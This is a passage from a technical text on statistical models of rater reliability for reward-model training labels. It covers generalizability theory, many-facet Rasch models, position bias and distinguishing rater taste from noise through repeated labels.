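With complete data, Kishore got the same estimates from both methods to three decimal places. Mixed models can also handle missing ratings. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no variance component changed by more than 0.001. Preference datasets are missing a far larger share of their ratings, so this test is little evidence of how well mixed models would work on them.

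### Why few raters give unstable estimates

The 500 labels come from only five raters, so the study has only five examples of how severe a rater can be. If the effects follow normal distributions, the estimate of the rater component has a standard error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the true value of 0.10. With 20 raters, the standard error would be about 0.04. The estimate of rater taste is more precise even with five raters (0.20, with a standard error of about 0.05), because it draws on 250 rater-output pairs.

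Kishore's simulation has the same pattern. Three AI models scored 120 texts, and the estimate for differences in the models' severity was 0.077 (95% interval 0.020 to 4.136). The estimate for the models' disagreements about particular texts was 0.154, with an interval of only 0.126 to 0.191. In earlier simulations that Shavelson and Webb describe, stable estimates of a facet's main effect required at least eight conditions of that facet.

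Estimates can also be negative, even though a variance can't be, because the analyst calculates them by subtraction and the amount subtracted is sometimes larger than the mean square. In the example, the estimated occasion component depends on the difference between just two sessions. If their average scores are nearly the same, the estimate falls below zero. This would happen in about four studies out of ten, although the true component is 0.02.

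Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative variance estimate with zero and using the zero in any later calculation. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses the negative value to calculate the other components and changes it to zero only in the published results. That seems better, since an early zero distorts the estimates that depend on it. Either way, a published zero from a small study is weak evidence that a facet doesn't matter. Shavelson and Webb favour Bayesian methods, which rule out negative variances and give a range of plausible values.

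### Why rater taste needs repeated labels

If the five raters score the 50 outputs only once, the analyst can estimate only an output component, a rater component and a remainder. The remainder would be 0.62, the sum of the 0.20 for rater taste and the 0.42 residual. Raters with no lasting tastes who made more slips could produce the same 0.62. The difference matters for the budget, because a developer can average out slips by asking the same rater again but needs different raters to average out tastes.

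A second session separates the two, but the residual still includes changes in a rater's opinion of one output that lasted only for that session. To separate those changes from slips, the rater would have to judge the same output twice in one session, and people would remember their first answer. A developer can easily do this with an AI rater by running the same model again with no memory of the first run.

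A single session also makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Opinions that all raters share only on that day are counted in the output component, which rises from 0.40 to 0.43. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, uses Brennan's name for this situation, "the problem of one". A study with only one condition of a facet cannot estimate that facet's component, and the facet's effects end up in other components.

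Developers who use a single AI judge with one prompt cannot isolate the judge's errors from its marks alone. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for error-free marks, although the judge was wrong on 4.7% of points. The near match was partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient.

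### When ranking matters and when level does

The importance of each component depends on how the developer uses the labels. Severity doesn't change how outputs rank, so relative error includes only the effects that can, which are the interactions with the output and the residual. For one label:

Relative error = 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.65

Generalizability coefficient = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.65) = 0.38

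If two raters scored the same outputs in separate sessions, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.38. Absolute error also includes the effects that move all scores up or down:

Absolute error = 0.65 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.80

Dependability coefficient = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.33

Only the ranking of the answers matters when one rater scores several in one sitting and the developer keeps the best. The level of the scores matters when a developer discards every answer that scores below 3, compares this month's average with last month's, or trains a reward model directly on ratings from many raters. In the last case, the model may treat a harsh rater's 3 and a lenient rater's 3 as equal quality.

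The lower relative error applies only if the same rater scores all the competing outputs in the same session. If a different rater scores each output in a different session, a strict rater can push a good output below a poor one, so the error is 0.80 for either purpose. Many rating datasets are closer to this second case.

The coefficients also depend, even for the same ratings, on whether the developer treats raters as random. If an assistant serves one person, that person is the only rater who matters, and their tastes are part of what the assistant should learn. The 0.20 therefore moves from the error to the universe score, and the generalizability coefficient becomes (0.40 + 0.20) / 1.05 = 0.57.

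The generalizability coefficient depends on how much the outputs differ as well as on rater error, so a low coefficient does not necessarily mean poor raters. If the variance among outputs were 0.10 instead of 0.40, the same raters with the same errors would have a coefficient of 0.13. Zhu simulated a judge with a constant error rate and moved its reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied in quality. Publishing the variance components is therefore more useful than publishing the coefficient alone. Other researchers can also use the components in a D-study, which projects the reliability of designs with more raters or sessions.

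### Binary labels

Thumbs up (1) or thumbs down (0) labels add another kind of noise because they are binary. If a rater gives an output a thumbs up with probability *p*, the label can vary between 1 and 0 even when *p* stays fixed. This Bernoulli variance equals *p*(1 − *p*). It is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half, and zero when the rater always gives the output the same label.

Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the variance of a binary label is the variance of *p* across outputs and raters plus the average Bernoulli variance. The analyst can split the first part among facets as before, in either probabilities or log-odds. *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models* describes the same choice in genetics, where effects add on a hidden scale but researchers observe only the resulting traits. The change from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear,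 and Lee and Harris warn that such a change of scale can markedly change reliability results.

Suppose two raters each judge the same two outputs. The better output adds 1 to the log-odds of a thumbs up, and the worse one subtracts 1. The lenient rater also adds 1, and the strict rater subtracts 1. With no rater taste, the lenient rater approves the better output 88% of the time and the worse one 50% of the time. The strict rater approves them 50% and 12% of the time. The average approval rate is 50%.

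Now suppose both outputs improve equally, which adds 2 to all the log-odds of approval. The lenient rater approves them 98% and 88% of the time and the strict rater 88% and 50%, so the average approval rate is 81%. The table gives each source's share of the variance of a single label.

| Source | Log-odds scale, both cases | Probability scale, 50% average approval | Probability scale, 81% average approval |
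|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 18.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Rater | 18.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Output-by-rater | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Noise in a single label | 62.2% | 71.0% | 77.9% |

On the probability scale, the output's share falls from 14.5% to 9.5%, although the outputs are as far apart in log-odds as before. An output-by-rater component also appears, even though neither rater has a particular taste. The lenient rater approves nearly everything, so that rater's approval rates for the two outputs differ by only 10 percentage points, compared with 38 for the strict rater. An analyst working in probabilities could mistake this ceiling effect for rater taste.

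The noise variance on the log-odds scale is set by convention, not estimated from the data. The analyst assumes that the rater feels some degree of approval, that random noise shifts it, and that the rater gives a thumbs up if the result is above zero. For the probabilities to follow the logistic formula, the noise must have a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Fixing this value sets the unit for all the other variance components, much as fixing β at 1 sets the unit for rewards.

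The log-odds scale is better for comparing batches with different approval rates, and reward models already use it. The probability scale is safer for deciding how many labels to buy, because a developer pays for actual thumbs up and down. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* similarly advises against plugging a log-odds correlation directly into a sample-size calculation for medical trials.

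Neither scale removes the need for repeated labels. If a rater labels an output once and gives it a thumbs up, the observed approval rate is 100%, whether the rater loved the output or was nearly undecided. Estimation is also harder with binary labels than with ratings. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark compared methods on simulated data with missing ratings in *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*. For continuous ratings, they recommend maximum likelihood, which most mixed-model software uses. For binary labels, they prefer Markov chain Monte Carlo, a Bayesian method that is slower but was more accurate.

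## Many-facet Rasch models: estimating each rater's severity and consistency

Many-facet Rasch models estimate each rater's severity, so an analyst can correct the score of an output that happened to get harsh raters. Generalizability theory estimates only how much raters differ in severity, not which ones are severe. Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960, with one term for a person's ability and one for a question's difficulty. John Michael Linacre added terms for raters and other facets in 1989.

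### The terms of the model

Suppose raters score chatbot answers from 1 to 4 on several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, model the log-odds of each rating against the rating one step below it:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a rating of *k*, θ is the output's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty, and α is the rater's severity. The threshold τₖ is the extra difficulty of the step from *k* − 1 to *k*. All the terms are in log-odds, so a one-unit increase in the rater's severity lowers the ratings as much as a one-unit decrease in the output's quality.

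Suppose an answer has a quality (θ) of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty (δ) of 0.5, and the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2. A lenient rater has a severity (α) of −1 and a severe rater has a severity of 1. For the lenient rater, θ − δ − α is 2, so the log-odds of the three steps are 4, 2 and 0. For the severe rater, θ − δ − α is 0, so the log-odds are 2, 0 and −2. To convert these to probabilities, a rating of 1 gets a weight of 1, and each higher rating gets the previous rating's weight multiplied by e^(log-odds) for that step. The probability of each rating is its weight divided by the total.

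| Rating | Lenient rater | Severe rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 44% |
| 3 | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 47% | 6% |
| Average rating | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The raters differ by 0.9 points on average for this answer. For an answer that is 4 units better, they differ by only 0.1 points, because both nearly always give it the top rating of 4. Adding a fixed number of points to every rating from a harsh rater would therefore overcorrect the best answers, while a correction in log-odds accounts for the scale's upper limit.

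### Correcting scores for severity

Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide published by the Council of Europe, applies the model to essays from a German language exam. Each essay received scores from two of 18 raters on three criteria, using a scale from 2 to 5. The raters had trained extensively, but their severities still ranged from −2.24 to 2.40, a range about a third as wide as that of the examinees' proficiency. Estimation error accounted for only about 2% of the variance among these severity estimates.

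The guide corrects each examinee's score with a "fair average", the score the model predicts from a rater of average severity. Examinee 111 was scored by the two harshest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the fair average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Examinee 213 had one very harsh and one very lenient rater, whose effects nearly cancelled out, so the correction only raised the average from 3.83 to 3.88. The correction changed the final level of 53 examinees, or 17%.

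The two harshest raters agreed well with each other because they were harsh in the same way, so measuring agreement between raters would not have revealed the problem with Examinee 111.

The correction is still uncertain for any one person. Examinee 111's proficiency estimate comes from six ratings and has a standard error of 0.81 log-odds. The model also assumes that a rater is equally severe with everyone, but the rater who was harshest overall gave this examinee 5, 5 and 4, more than the other rater's three 4s.

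### Centrality

Two raters can be equally severe and still use the scale differently. A rater with high centrality mostly gives middle ratings, while one with high extremity mostly gives ratings near the ends. The model can represent this by giving each rater their own thresholds.

For the severe rater in the example, thresholds of −2, 0 and 2 put 12% of ratings at the ends of the scale (1 or 4). Spreading the thresholds to −4, 0 and 4 lowers this to 2%, and squeezing them to −0.5, 0 and 0.5 raises it to 38%. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality, because an output's quality has to change a lot before the rating leaves the middle. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyses summary ratings collected by OpenAI and measures centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds.

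Giving each judge their own thresholds may not change the results much. Linacre and colleagues tried this on a certification exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges scored 287 candidates. Correcting for severity made a large difference for some candidates. After the correction, one with 25 points out of 45 and another with 33 had almost the same estimated ability. Adding individual thresholds hardly changed the ranking, and the estimates with and without them had a rank correlation of 0.998. These judges were well trained, and a less experienced group might differ more in how it uses the scale.

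### Fit statistics

Linacre's equation has no term for a rater's consistency. Analysts assume that all raters are equally consistent and check this afterwards with fit statistics.

For each rating, the analyst subtracts the model's predicted average and divides by the predicted standard deviation to get a standardized residual. For the severe rater in the example, the predicted average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.70. If this rater gives the answer a 4, the standardized residual is 1.5 / 0.70 = 2.1, and its square is 4.6. A rater's outfit is the average of these squares over all their ratings. Infit is a weighted average that gives more weight to ratings that are hard to predict under the model, so a single unexpected rating of an obviously excellent output affects infit less than outfit.

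Both statistics should be close to 1. A higher value means the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, and a lower value means the ratings vary too little, perhaps because the rater stays in the middle of the scale or copies a partner. Linacre suggests accepting values from 0.5 to 1.5, but other researchers prefer a narrower range, such as 0.7 to 1.3. In the German exam, the highest infit was 1.39.

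Fit is relative to the rest of the panel, so a rater with a value near 1 may still be imprecise. If every rater became noisier to the same degree, the estimated differences in quality would shrink and the fit statistics would stay near 1. The Boltzmann model has the same trade-off between β and the size of the rewards.

### Why raters need shared outputs

When two groups of raters have scored entirely different outputs, we cannot use the model to tell whether one group had harsher raters and better outputs than the other, however many ratings there are. The model depends on θ − α, so every probability stays the same if we add 1 to the severity of every rater in one group and 1 to the quality of every output that group scored.

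Having raters score some of the same outputs solves this problem, and the links between raters can be indirect. If Ana and Ben have scored some of the same outputs, and so have Ben and Chloe, the model can compare Ana with Chloe. Little overlap is needed. In the Council of Europe guide's example with four raters and ten examinees, nine examinees have one rater each and the tenth has all four. That links everyone with 13 pairings of rater and examinee, while a fully crossed design would need 40. In the German exam, one rater rescored two of the essays scored by each of the other 17 raters. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups that could not be compared with one another.

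The histotechnology exam used no double scoring. Three judges each scored five of a candidate's 15 tasks, and the combinations of judges rotated. Judges were linked through the candidates they shared, which works only if a single ability underlies all 15 tasks.

When raters share only a few outputs, the model can place them on the same severity scale, but the estimates may be poor. If four raters share only one output, a rater who dislikes that output will look severe on everything. Another option is to assign outputs to raters at random, which justifies adding the assumption that each rater's outputs are equally good on average. This assumption is only roughly true when each rater scores few outputs.

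### Particular raters and the population of raters

Many-facet Rasch models and generalizability theory can use the same ratings for different purposes. Generalizability theory estimates how much raters vary in the population they came from. A rater variance component of 0.10 helps a developer predict how much a new panel would vary, but correcting individual labels requires a severity estimate for each rater, which a many-facet Rasch model provides. If the model estimates one rater's severity at 2.40, the developer can use that estimate to correct the rater's labels, but not to predict the severity of the next rater hired.

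Estimates of individual raters' severity are more useful to a company with a permanent panel than to one that recruits new crowdworkers every week, although the second company could still use them to correct labels it already has. Some analysts assume that the raters' severities come from a common distribution, and estimate that distribution together with each rater's severity.

The approaches also differ in how they treat disagreement between raters. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from the manual for the leading software, describes each rater as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine". The Council of Europe guide similarly quotes advice that training should aim to make raters consistent with themselves. Analysts can then correct for stable differences in severity, but they cannot correct ratings from someone whose standards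 keep changing.

### Discrimination as a beta with several parts

Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, argue that raters differ in consistency as well as in severity and use of the scale, and that leaving out any of these makes the estimates of quality less accurate. Generalized models therefore multiply the log-odds by a discrimination, φ. In the version by Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, each combination of rater and criterion has its own φ:

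ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = φ(θ − δₖ)

ln φ = λ + ξ

δₖ combines everything that makes the step to *k* harder, including the rater's severity. The criterion term λ is high if the criterion clearly separates good outputs from bad ones, and the rater term ξ is high if the rater does.

Suppose λ is 0.3 for accuracy. A sharp rater with a ξ of 0.7 has a φ of e^1.0, or 2.7. A dull rater with a ξ of −0.7 has a φ of e^−0.4, or 0.67. Both give thumbs up or thumbs down to a good answer, one unit above their common threshold, and to a poor answer, one unit below it. The sharp rater approves the good answer 94% of the time and the poor one 6% of the time, while the dull rater approves them 66% and 34% of the time.

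These probabilities come from the Boltzmann formula, with φ in place of β and θ − δ in place of the reward gap. The same is true of longer scales. If Sₖ is the sum of θ − δ over all the steps up to rating *k*, the probability of that rating is:

P(rating *k*) = e^(φSₖ) / (the sum of e^(φSₕ) over all ratings *h*)

This is a Boltzmann choice among ratings, with Sₖ in place of the reward. Sₖ measures how well a rating suits the output rather than how good the output is. Discrimination is therefore a β split across facets, and the simpler models are special cases.

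| Model | Discrimination (β) | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Single-temperature Boltzmann | One value for all labels | None |
| Many-facet Rasch | One value for all labels, set to 1 | One value per rater |
| Generalized many-facet Rasch | A criterion part times a rater part | One value per rater, or per rater and criterion |

When one rater compares two outputs, severity cancels out, but discrimination does not.

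Because the model adds the terms on a log scale, their effects multiply, so a rater with twice the average discrimination on accuracy must also have twice the average on clarity. To represent a rater whose reliability depends on the subject matter, the model would need a further term for each pairing of rater and subject.

### Biases toward particular outputs

A rater who likes one output more than other raters do may score it higher on every criterion. Mignemi and colleagues model this bias with a term that raises or lowers the rater's severity for that output, and they estimate how much the term varies for each rater. A rater can therefore be inconsistent in two ways, by responding weakly to quality or by reacting strongly to particular outputs.

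The model can estimate this bias from a single session because the rater scores each output on several criteria, and the bias shifts those scores together. If the rater gave only one overall rating per output, the bias would be hard to distinguish from random noise. Determining whether the bias reflects a lasting taste or a passing impression still requires a second session.

The model also has a term for outputs that are unusually good or bad on one criterion relative to their overall quality. Without this term, an analysis can become overconfident. If an answer is well written but otherwise mediocre, 20 more ratings of its writing reveal little about its overall quality, but the ordinary model counts each rating as new evidence of that quality.

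### Order effects, learning and fatigue

The models so far don't account for the order in which a rater judged the outputs. Mignemi and colleagues include it in two ways.

A many-facet Rasch model can let a rater's severity depend on the true quality of the previous output, multiplied by a coefficient ρ for that rater. If ρ is 0.5, an output of quality 2 makes the rater one unit more severe on the next output, as if the rater were comparing the two. If ρ is negative, a good output makes the rater more lenient on the next one.

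They also let discrimination change with position in the sequence, by adding a term to its logarithm:

ln φ = λ + ξ + νₜ

The term νₜ follows a smooth curve that all the raters share. It rises if raters learn as they go and falls if they tire.

Mignemi and colleagues fitted the model to odour ratings from 100 people, chosen at random from the 863 who had rated odours at home. Each person rated ten of the 58 odours on several scales, and the analysis used four of these scales: pleasant, warm, familiar and edible. They also analysed a dental school exam in Tokyo in which five raters scored 30 students on 30 items, such as listening to the patient's concerns. The table gives the WAIC, an estimate of how badly a model would predict new data, so lower is better.

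| Model | Odours | Dental exam |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized model | 11,159 | 3,352 |
| With biases toward particular subjects | 9,660 | 2,294 |
| With order effects as well | 9,646 | 2,269 |

"Subjects" are the odours or students, which correspond to outputs. The middle model, which has no order effects, achieved nearly all the improvement. It is unclear how much of this came from including the raters' biases, since that model also adds the term for subjects that are unusually good or bad on one criterion.

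The clearest order effect was learning. Discrimination for the first odour was 0.86 times the average and rose to a peak of about 1.10 times the average around the eighth or ninth. People smelled the odours in different orders, so it is unlikely that the later odours were just easier to tell apart. After the peak, discrimination fell to 1.05, too small a drop to be good evidence of fatigue.

Evidence that the previous subject influenced ratings was weak. Some raters of odours had large estimates of ρ, but their 95% intervals included zero. The intervals also included zero for all five raters in the dental exam, where nobody had recorded the order of marking, so the researchers used the dataset's row order instead.

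The dental exam is better evidence that raters differ in discrimination. The highest point estimate of a rater's discrimination was about 2.1 times the lowest. For the rater with the lowest estimate, the variance of biases toward particular students was also nearly three times that of any other rater. Raters could also be strict on only one item. Two were much harsher than the rest on whether a student had asked for the necessary information about each disease, and used that item almost as a pass-or-fail question.

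Simulations suggest that modelling order effects reduces accuracy only slightly when there are none. With 30 subjects and five raters, the average error in the subjects' estimated quality was 0.74 for the dynamic model and 0.71 for the static one when order had no effect. When order did have an effect, the error was 0.75 for the dynamic model and 0.89 for the static one. The simulated data came from these same models, so the results show what happens when the assumptions are right.

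Applying the dynamic model to reward labels would require knowing the order in which each rater assigned their labels. Timestamps could show this only if the dataset also identifies the raters. Another limitation is that all raters share one curve, even though one may tire while another is still learning. Mignemi and colleagues report that estimating a separate curve for each rater would require many more subjects and criteria.

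### The dispute over invariance

Many followers of Rasch reject models in which discrimination varies. They want a comparison between two outputs to give the same result for every rater, a property called invariance. In the ordinary Rasch model, a rater's severity lowers the log-odds of approval by the same amount for both outputs. If the outputs are 2 units apart in quality, their log-odds of approval therefore differ by 2 for every rater. In the generalized model, the difference is 5.4 for the sharp rater in the example and 1.3 for the dull one.

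Comparisons between raters also become harder to interpret, because which rater is more severe depends on the answer. The sharp rater approves the poor answer less often than the dull rater (6% against 34%) but the good answer more often (94% against 66%).

Another advantage of equal discrimination is that an output's total score contains all the information in the ratings about its quality, if raters score the same outputs on the same criteria. With unequal discrimination, the analyst has to estimate how much more weight to give ratings from sharper raters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, gives a converse theorem for right-or-wrong answers. If the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, and the total score contains all the information about ability, the model must be the Rasch model.

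*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which fits Linacre's equation to hate-speech ratings by nine language models, explains that in the Rasch tradition the data must fit the model. If a rater fits badly, the analyst should therefore find out what is wrong with the rater, the criteria or the concept being measured, because adding a parameter would hide the problem. The textbook calls this approach prescriptive, in contrast to the descriptive approach of choosing whichever model fits the data.

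The objection's main weakness is that a Rasch model provides invariance only when the data fit it, as the Council of Europe guide acknowledges. If one rater is twice as discriminating as another, assuming they are equal does not make their comparisons invariant. It gives the less discriminating rater's mistakes too much weight, as does using a single β for careless and careful raters.

The objection to the generalized model is also overstated. As long as every φ is positive, and setting aside any biases toward particular outputs, all raters are more likely to approve the better of two outputs, though how much more likely varies by rater.

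A stronger argument for equal discrimination is that it requires less data, because every extra parameter has to be estimated for each new rater. Linacre and colleagues preferred common thresholds for their judges for the same reason.

The choice depends partly on what an analyst can do about a bad rater. An exam board can retrain an erratic examiner and have the essays marked again. A developer with a finished set of reward labels often can't, and must either discard that rater's labels or give them less weight. Estimating the rater's discrimination seems better than discarding all their labels when there are many of them. If there are only a few, partial pooling would keep the estimate close to the average.

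## Applying facets to pairwise comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons, but many-facet Rasch models describe ratings. A model of comparisons can omit terms that raise or lower both outputs' scores equally, because they don't affect which output wins. It also needs an extra term for presentation order, because a rater may favour whichever output comes first.

### A combined model

Suppose a rater reads output A and then output B. The following model joins the Boltzmann model to the facets:

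log-odds of picking A = β × [r(A) − r(B) + t(A) − t(B)] + p

ln β = b₀ + b(rater) + b(feedback type) + b(task) + b(stage) + b(occasion)

The reward r is the same for every rater. The taste t(A) is how much more this rater values A than other raters do, in units of reward. The position bias p is how much the rater favors the output that comes first, in log-odds. The discrimination β has a starting value, b₀, and an adjustment for each facet. The adjustment for feedback type matters only when an analyst fits comparisons together with other types of labels.

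As in the generalized Rasch model, the adjustments multiply. Suppose b₀ is 0, the rater's adjustment is 0.3, the task's is −0.5, and the others are 0. Then β is e^−0.2, or 0.82. If A is shown first and is better by 2, the rater's tastes favour B by 0.5, and the position bias is 0.3, the log-odds are 0.82 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.53, so the rater picks A 82% of the time. If B is shown first, the position bias counts against A, and the rater picks A 72% of the time.

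The position bias is outside the brackets, so β does not multiply it. A rater who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones may therefore still favour the one shown first.

### Why severity cancels

A rater with severity α has an impression of r(A) + t(A) − α for output A and r(B) + t(B) − α for output B. A comparison depends only on the difference between these impressions, so α cancels. One rater gave the two answers about South Africa 6 and 3, and a harsher rater gave them 5 and 2, but the gap was 3 both times.

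The subtraction also removes the effects of a mood that makes a rater harsher for a whole session and of the prompt's difficulty, since both outputs answer the same prompt. In generalizability theory terms, the rater, occasion and rater-by-occasion components disappear, leaving only the components of relative error.

The occasion affects only β, so the equation has no term for raters changing their minds about particular outputs. If stress changes what raters reward, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, the equation would have to let raters' tastes vary by occasion.

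Severity can return when an analyst builds comparisons out of ratings. If one rater scored A and another scored B, the difference in their severities stays in the result. Severity can matter even when one person gave both ratings. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset on decisions in mental healthcare, turns clinicians' ratings into comparisons and drops the ties. A lenient rater who gives two good answers top marks therefore contributes no comparison between them, while a stricter rater who gives them 4 and 3 contributes one.

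### Published versions of the parts

The full equation combines parts from several papers. The sum for ln β comes from Mignemi and colleagues' model of ratings. Other researchers have given raters, prompt types and feedback types their own βs, and the adjustment for training stage extends that pattern.

The taste term has several precedents. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own utility for every response, which corresponds to r + t. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model, BARP, in which each rater can favour or disfavour a whole group of items.

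They also describe FactorBT, which handles position differently. In FactorBT, a rater sometimes ignores quality and follows an irrelevant feature such as the item's place on the screen. A large gap in quality therefore cannot outweigh the bias, whereas in the combined equation it can. Neither model made much difference in their tests on faces and reading passages. BARP was less than 0.2 percentage points more accurate than plain Bradley–Terry on both datasets. FactorBT gained 1.4 points on the reading passages but less than 0.2 on the faces. The tests used questions with correct answers, which leave less room for taste than a choice between chatbot answers does.

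A brief literature search found no study that fits the whole model to reward labels. The closest match is *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), in which 455 listeners made 13,649 choices between clips from six text-to-speech systems. Both clips in a pair had the same words. Half the listeners chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would rather talk to.

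The model has a strength for each system, an overall position bias, each listener's own position bias, and each listener's own view of each system. These correspond to r, p and t. It also separates a system's strength from the effects of the particular voice and recording. But it assumes that all listeners have the same discrimination. The labels also concern speech and were not for training a reward model.

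Two studies of written text include fewer of the terms. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) analyzes people's choices between stories written by reasoning and non-reasoning language models, with one random effect for the pair of stories and another for the annotator. The annotator effect measures each person's taste for the reasoning model's stories. When the researchers resampled only the pairs, people preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in at least 99.9% of resamples. The preference was no longer statistically significant once they also accounted for differences between annotators. In six of the study's 18 fits, the estimated variance between pairs was zero, which suggests that the data were too sparse to support even this small model.

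*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) models AI judges' votes between two answers. Its model includes the order of the answers and lets the effects of some answer features vary with the type of question. It fits a separate equation for each judge, so differences between judges appear as differences between the equations.

### Position bias and swapped order

Suppose β is 1, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and the rater has a position bias of 0.5 toward the first response. With A first, the log-odds of picking A are 1.5, a probability of 82%. With B first, they are 0.5, a probability of 62%. The average of the two log-odds gives the reward gap, and half their difference gives the position bias. If the rater only sees A first, a reward gap of 1.5 with no position bias fits the labels equally well.

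Each rater doesn't have to see every pair in both orders. Girard and colleagues played each pair in both orders, but to different listeners. Each listener judged up to 30 pairs, so someone who kept choosing the first clip, whichever system it came from, would stand out.

If the items are not shown in random order, an imbalance in the choices is hard to interpret. In the comparisons for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators chose option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. Some may have leaned strongly toward A regardless of the item, or A may often have been the better item. The share of ties also ranged from 0% to 25.7%, which could explain some of the spread.

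Measures of accuracy and agreement can easily miss position bias. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that when the better answer comes first half the time, favouring the first answer helps as often as it hurts. In the example above, the rater picks the better answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 73% for a rater with no position bias. Two raters can also share the bias, which makes them agree more. Swapping the order of the answers exposes the bias because a biased rater then contradicts earlier choices.

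### Two populations with identical labels

Repeated labels are the main way to separate taste from noise. Suppose many raters compare outputs X and Y. In population A, every rater picks X with probability 0.75. In population B, three quarters of the raters always pick X and one quarter always pick Y.

If each rater labels the pair once, 75% of the labels favour X in both populations. The log-odds are 1.10, so if the reward gap is 1, a developer will estimate a β of 1.10 for both. This estimate is correct for population A but not for population B, where every rater is consistent and all the disagreement comes from differences in taste.

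Agreement between raters does not distinguish the two populations either, because two different raters pick the same output in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases in both. The populations differ only when the same rater judges the pair again. The table adds population C, in which half the raters always pick X and the other half have no preference and pick at random.

| | Population A | Population B | Population C |
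|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour X | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Two different raters agree | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The same rater agrees with their earlier choice | 62.5% | 100% | 75% |

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the general result. They count a choice of X as +1 and a choice of Y as −1, and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance of raters' long-run average choices. The rate at which different raters disagree, minus the rate at which a rater disagrees with their own earlier choice, equals τ/2.

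In population A, every rater's average is 0.5, so τ is 0 and the two rates are equal. In population B, the averages are +1 and −1, so τ is 0.75 and the rates differ by 37.5 percentage points. In population C, the averages are +1 and 0, so τ is 0.25 and the rates differ by 12.5 points.

Saravanan and colleagues also prove that collecting more anonymous single labels cannot solve the problem. Any test that uses only those labels will be wrong at least half the time in one population or the other. A few repeats would distinguish A from B. If ten raters from population A each judged the pair twice, the chance that all ten repeated their first choice would be 0.9%. Real populations are probably mixtures of these cases, so they would require many more repeats.

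The proof assumes that a rater's two choices are independent given their lasting preference. If raters remember their first answer and stick to it, population A will look like population B. Position bias has a similar effect when the outputs stay in the same order, because someone who always picks the first output will repeat every choice. Some repeats should therefore swap the order.

Repeated labels alone cannot show that half of population C has no preference, because the labels would look the same if those raters had a real preference each time but it changed at random from one repeat to the next. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain or call a tie resolves this, because it reveals how many have no preference.

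Repeats are less important when a rater's preference follows a recognizable feature. If a rater prefers short answers, 30 different pairs can show this without any repeats, provided the dataset identifies the rater. Girard and colleagues estimated listeners' views of each system in this way, since each listener heard a system about ten times. But without repeats, a preference for one particular output that no recorded feature predicts will still look like noise.

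### How tastes flatten the fitted slope

Differences in taste between raters also lower the β a developer estimates from pooled labels. Suppose every rater has a β of 1, and the taste difference t(A) − t(B) is normally distributed across raters with mean 0 and variance 4. A developer who ignores rater identities and fits a single β gets about 0.65.

A standard approximation explains this figure. Logistic noise behaves much like normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.7, or a variance of 2.89. Adding the taste variance of 4 gives a total of 6.89. The slope shrinks in proportion to the increase in the standard deviation, so it falls to √(2.89 / 6.89) = 0.65 of its original value. In general:

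fitted slope ≈ true slope / √(1 + 0.346 × taste variance)

The taste variance in this formula is on the log-odds scale, so it is β² times the variance in units of reward. An exact calculation gives a slightly different slope at each reward gap:

| Reward gap | A rater with no taste either way picks the better output | All raters pooled | Slope implied by the pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 0.61 |
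| 3 | 95% | 87% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98.6% | 0.71 |

The implied slope rises with the gap here, whereas it falls when careful and careless raters share a dataset. In principle, an analyst could use the direction of the bend to guess whether raters differ in taste or in discrimination. But the bend is slight, and it depends on the assumption that tastes are normally distributed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that there is no bend if tastes follow a Gumbel distribution. The pooled labels then follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, even if every rater is perfectly consistent.

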